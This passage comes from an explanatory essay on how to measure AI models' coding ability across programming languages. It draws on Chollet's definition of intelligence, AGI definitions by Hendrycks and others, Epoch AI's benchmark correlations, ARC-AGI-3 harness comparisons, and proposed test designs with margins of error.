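| Python, C++, Java | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Rust, Go, TypeScript | 55.6 | 70.2 |

Qwen leads by 3.3 points for the first company and trails by 14.6 for the second. For a company that uses all six languages, let *w* be the share of its work in Python, C++ and Java. Qwen then has the higher score only if

3.3*w* > 14.6(1 − *w*)

or if *w* is above about 82%. Even then its lead would be doubtful, because 3.3 points is less than the standard error of a single score on 131 problems. The 14.6-point gap is far too large to dismiss in this way.

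The weights are invented, but every overall score depends on some choice of weights. If all twelve languages count equally, GPT-OSS ranks first, with 67.8% to Qwen's 64.0%. If each model is judged by its worst language, DeepSeek-R1-0528 ranks marginally first. It scores at least 55.0% in every language, while GPT-OSS scores 54.1% in Scala and Qwen scores 47.7% in Rust.

An average can also hide the difference between a specialist and an all-rounder. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averages 22.7% over the twelve languages and Seed-Coder-8B averages 23.0%, but Nemotron is strong in Python and very weak in Rust, while Seed-Coder is about equally good in all twelve. A geometric mean, which multiplies the twelve scores and takes the twelfth root, gives low scores more weight. Nemotron's geometric mean is 16.4% and Seed-Coder's is 22.9%.

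### Why an uneven profile might count against a model

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet gives a reason to discount high scores in familiar languages. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. He argues that developers can make a system skilled at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A high Python score might therefore reflect only how much Python the model was trained on, and a much lower score in Rust would suggest that it generalizes poorly.

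Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the program it produces. For example, he treats a training algorithm for games as an intelligent system and the network it outputs for one game as a "skill program". A single-attempt coding score therefore mostly measures skill the model already has. A test in which a coding agent reads a guide, runs experiments and improves its tools is closer to what he wants to measure, because the agent acquires skill during the test.

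He also gives a formula for how much a task demands beyond the training examples:

generalization difficulty = *H*(*S* | *T*) / *H*(*S*)

*S* is the shortest program that does well enough in the test, and *T* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. *H*(*S*) is the length of *S*, and *H*(*S* | *T*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *T*. If *S* is 1,000 bits long and the shortest program that produces it from *T* is 200 bits long, the difficulty is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If *T* already does well enough in the test, the difficulty is about zero. No general method can compute these lengths, so the formula is more useful for thinking about tests than for scoring them.

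Chollet's definition of intelligence allows for a system with uneven abilities. He treats generality as a matter of degree, tied to a chosen range of tasks, and says that valuing one range over another is entirely subjective. Deciding how much weight to give each programming language is a small example of such a choice. He doesn't present his definition as the only valid one, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his ideas, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills.

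A definition that compares AI with an educated person is harder to meet for a model with uneven abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as an educated adult's. The paper adapts human psychological tests to score AI in ten areas, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

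Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a model's strengths compensate for its weaknesses and make it look more general than it is. One example is loading an entire codebase into a model's context because the model can't remember it from earlier work. They say that an AI with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would still be functionally impaired, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

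*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every area. It compares several ways of combining the ten scores. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 a total of zero, even though only one of its scores is zero.

None of the ten areas is programming, so these totals are only indirect evidence about coding. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. A model could fall well short of their definition and still do a lot of paid programming.

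### What correlated scores show

The main evidence on the other side is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research organization Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's description of its method gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures.)

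In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. The next most important pattern was being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. Claude models showed this pattern most strongly, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

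The pattern has partly persisted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still do better at software engineering than their overall results imply. In mathematics, however, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their overall level.

Epoch suggests two explanations for why scores on different tasks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them.

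Rare languages could help show whether a model's coding performance depends mostly on a single ability or on separate ones. If it depends mostly on one, a better model should improve in Fortran even if no one works on its Fortran, whereas if the abilities are separate, its Fortran should lag until a developer works on it. Researchers disagree about how many abilities underlie the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study that found three and another that found one.

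The correlations may also overstate how closely scores on different benchmarks track each other among current models. Epoch points out that its estimates rest on few models, and that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when the models tested have a wide range of release dates. For example, GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will do worse than Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any test.

Scores in different languages can agree much less among models of similar age, even on identical problems. For the ten entries with the highest averages in Ivanova and colleagues' main results, the rank correlation is 0.98 between Python and C++ but only 0.60 between Python and Rust. These figures are rough because some entries are the same model at different reasoning settings.

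Scores on two benchmarks can correlate perfectly even when every model does worse on one of them. If every model solved half as many problems in Fortran as in Python, the two rankings would be identical, but every model would still be weak in Fortran. The index that Epoch builds from these scores can't show this kind of weakness. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, its method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on the same scale. If all models did badly in Fortran, the method would rate the Fortran benchmark as difficult rather than the models as less capable.

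### People are uneven too

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd points out that employers fill most jobs with specialists, not randomly selected people. Nobody concludes that a programmer lacks general intelligence just because they know Python but not Rust. Chollet also describes human intelligence as highly specialized. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are worse than one of the simplest computer methods at finding the longest route.

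A standard that requires strength in every area would exclude most people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties. According to the paper, a system that beats the human median on all ten is likely to do well in many real settings. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all ten. If each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would.

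This comparison is a better answer to the objection that models have uneven skills than to the objection that they learn poorly. A good Python programmer who moves to a Rust team can learn Rust on the job and still know it the following year, but a model keeps only its saved notes unless its developer trains it again. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test learning from experience. Epoch said the results suggested that AI struggled with it.

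Tools also complicate the comparison. If an agent writes correct Rust because it can run the compiler and fix its mistakes, it has the ability an employer needs, as long as the compiler is also available on the job. Human programmers work this way too. The objection about contortions applies when the substitute for a missing ability stops working. Hendrycks and colleagues say that long contexts take a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated knowledge. An hour-long test wouldn't reveal that problem.

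### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports best scores for the model of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). The table shows the results and costs at three levels of reasoning effort.

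| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than in its best run with the Standard harness, and the Provider Adapter run was slightly cheaper.

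Similarly, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing with these settings because it trains and deploys its models with them. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Standard harness is better for ranking models, while the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what OpenAI's customers can achieve.

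Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The same problem affects newer scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November 2026, but the entries don't specify the harness. Comparing them with Astra's 62.7% could greatly exaggerate the progress made in two months.

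The results are good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but it doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

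Astra did not have a similar lead in programming. TNW reports that at launch Astra tied with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, scoring 67 on the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It also did worse than its predecessor in scientific Python.

A claim about AI coding ability in a programming language has to be as specific about the system as it is about the language. For example, "GPT-5.4 can write Brainfuck" is nearly true if the model runs as an agent that can write programs to generate the Brainfuck code, but mostly false if it can't. A useful score is reported with the model, its reasoning effort, the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the budget.

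### A test that would separate the claims

To measure breadth, researchers should give every model identical tasks in every language and publish each language's score with a margin of error. Identical tasks also make the margins smaller. Let *b* be the share of tasks that a model solves only in Python, *r* the share it solves only in Rust, and *n* the number of tasks. The difference between its scores is *b* − *r*, and the 95% margin is approximately

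1.96 × √((*b* + *r* − (*b* − *r*)²) / *n*)

Suppose a model scores 70% in Python and 65% in Rust on the same 131 tasks, solving 10% of them only in Python and 5% only in Rust. The margin of error is 6.6 points, so the five-point gap could be due to chance. If each language had its own 131 tasks, the margin would be 11.3 points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 227 shared tasks, or about 670 separate tasks in each language.

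To measure learning, researchers need a language that the model has never seen. A developer could remove a real language from a model's training data, but code and discussion of it are so widespread that some would probably remain. Outside researchers can instead invent a language with a conventional design and keep it private. They should give models and human programmers the same guide and interpreter, then record how many problems each has solved after 10, 100 and 1,000 test runs. ARC Prize obtained its human baseline similarly, by counting the actions of about 500 members of the public.

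Researchers should test each model without tools, with an interpreter, and as a full agent that can save files and write helper programs. They should run the agent in both a common harness and the one the model's developer recommends. They should also report the cost of every run, because a higher-scoring run can cost less than a lower-scoring one, as Astra's results show.

Measuring usefulness would require a separate set of tasks from real projects, with each language weighted by how much people use it at work. Programmers should review the code changes without knowing who or what wrote them, and the results should account for the time they spend.

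The table shows how far four existing evaluations meet these requirements.

| Requirement | Multi-LCB | SWE-bench Multilingual | Sharma and colleagues | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical tasks in each language | Yes | No | Yes | Doesn't test languages |
| Scores by language, with margins | Yes | By language in 2025, but only overall in the latest scores | Yes | Doesn't test languages |
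| Material held out of training | Recent problems, familiar languages | No | Rare languages with public documentation | New games, some not public |
| With and without tools | No | No | With and without generators | Two harnesses |
| Cost | No | Spending limit in 2025 | Token use | Yes |

Multi-LCB comes closest to measuring breadth, although its published margins of error appear to cover only variation between runs, not the choice of problems. Sharma and colleagues do more to measure learning, but Brainfuck is so awkward to write that their scores mix unfamiliarity with difficulty. SWE-bench Multilingual is the only one of the four with tasks from real software projects, but it has no human review of the finished code. An invented language would fill the largest gap, but researchers would have to replace it regularly, because later models could train on it once anyone published its guide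 or solutions.
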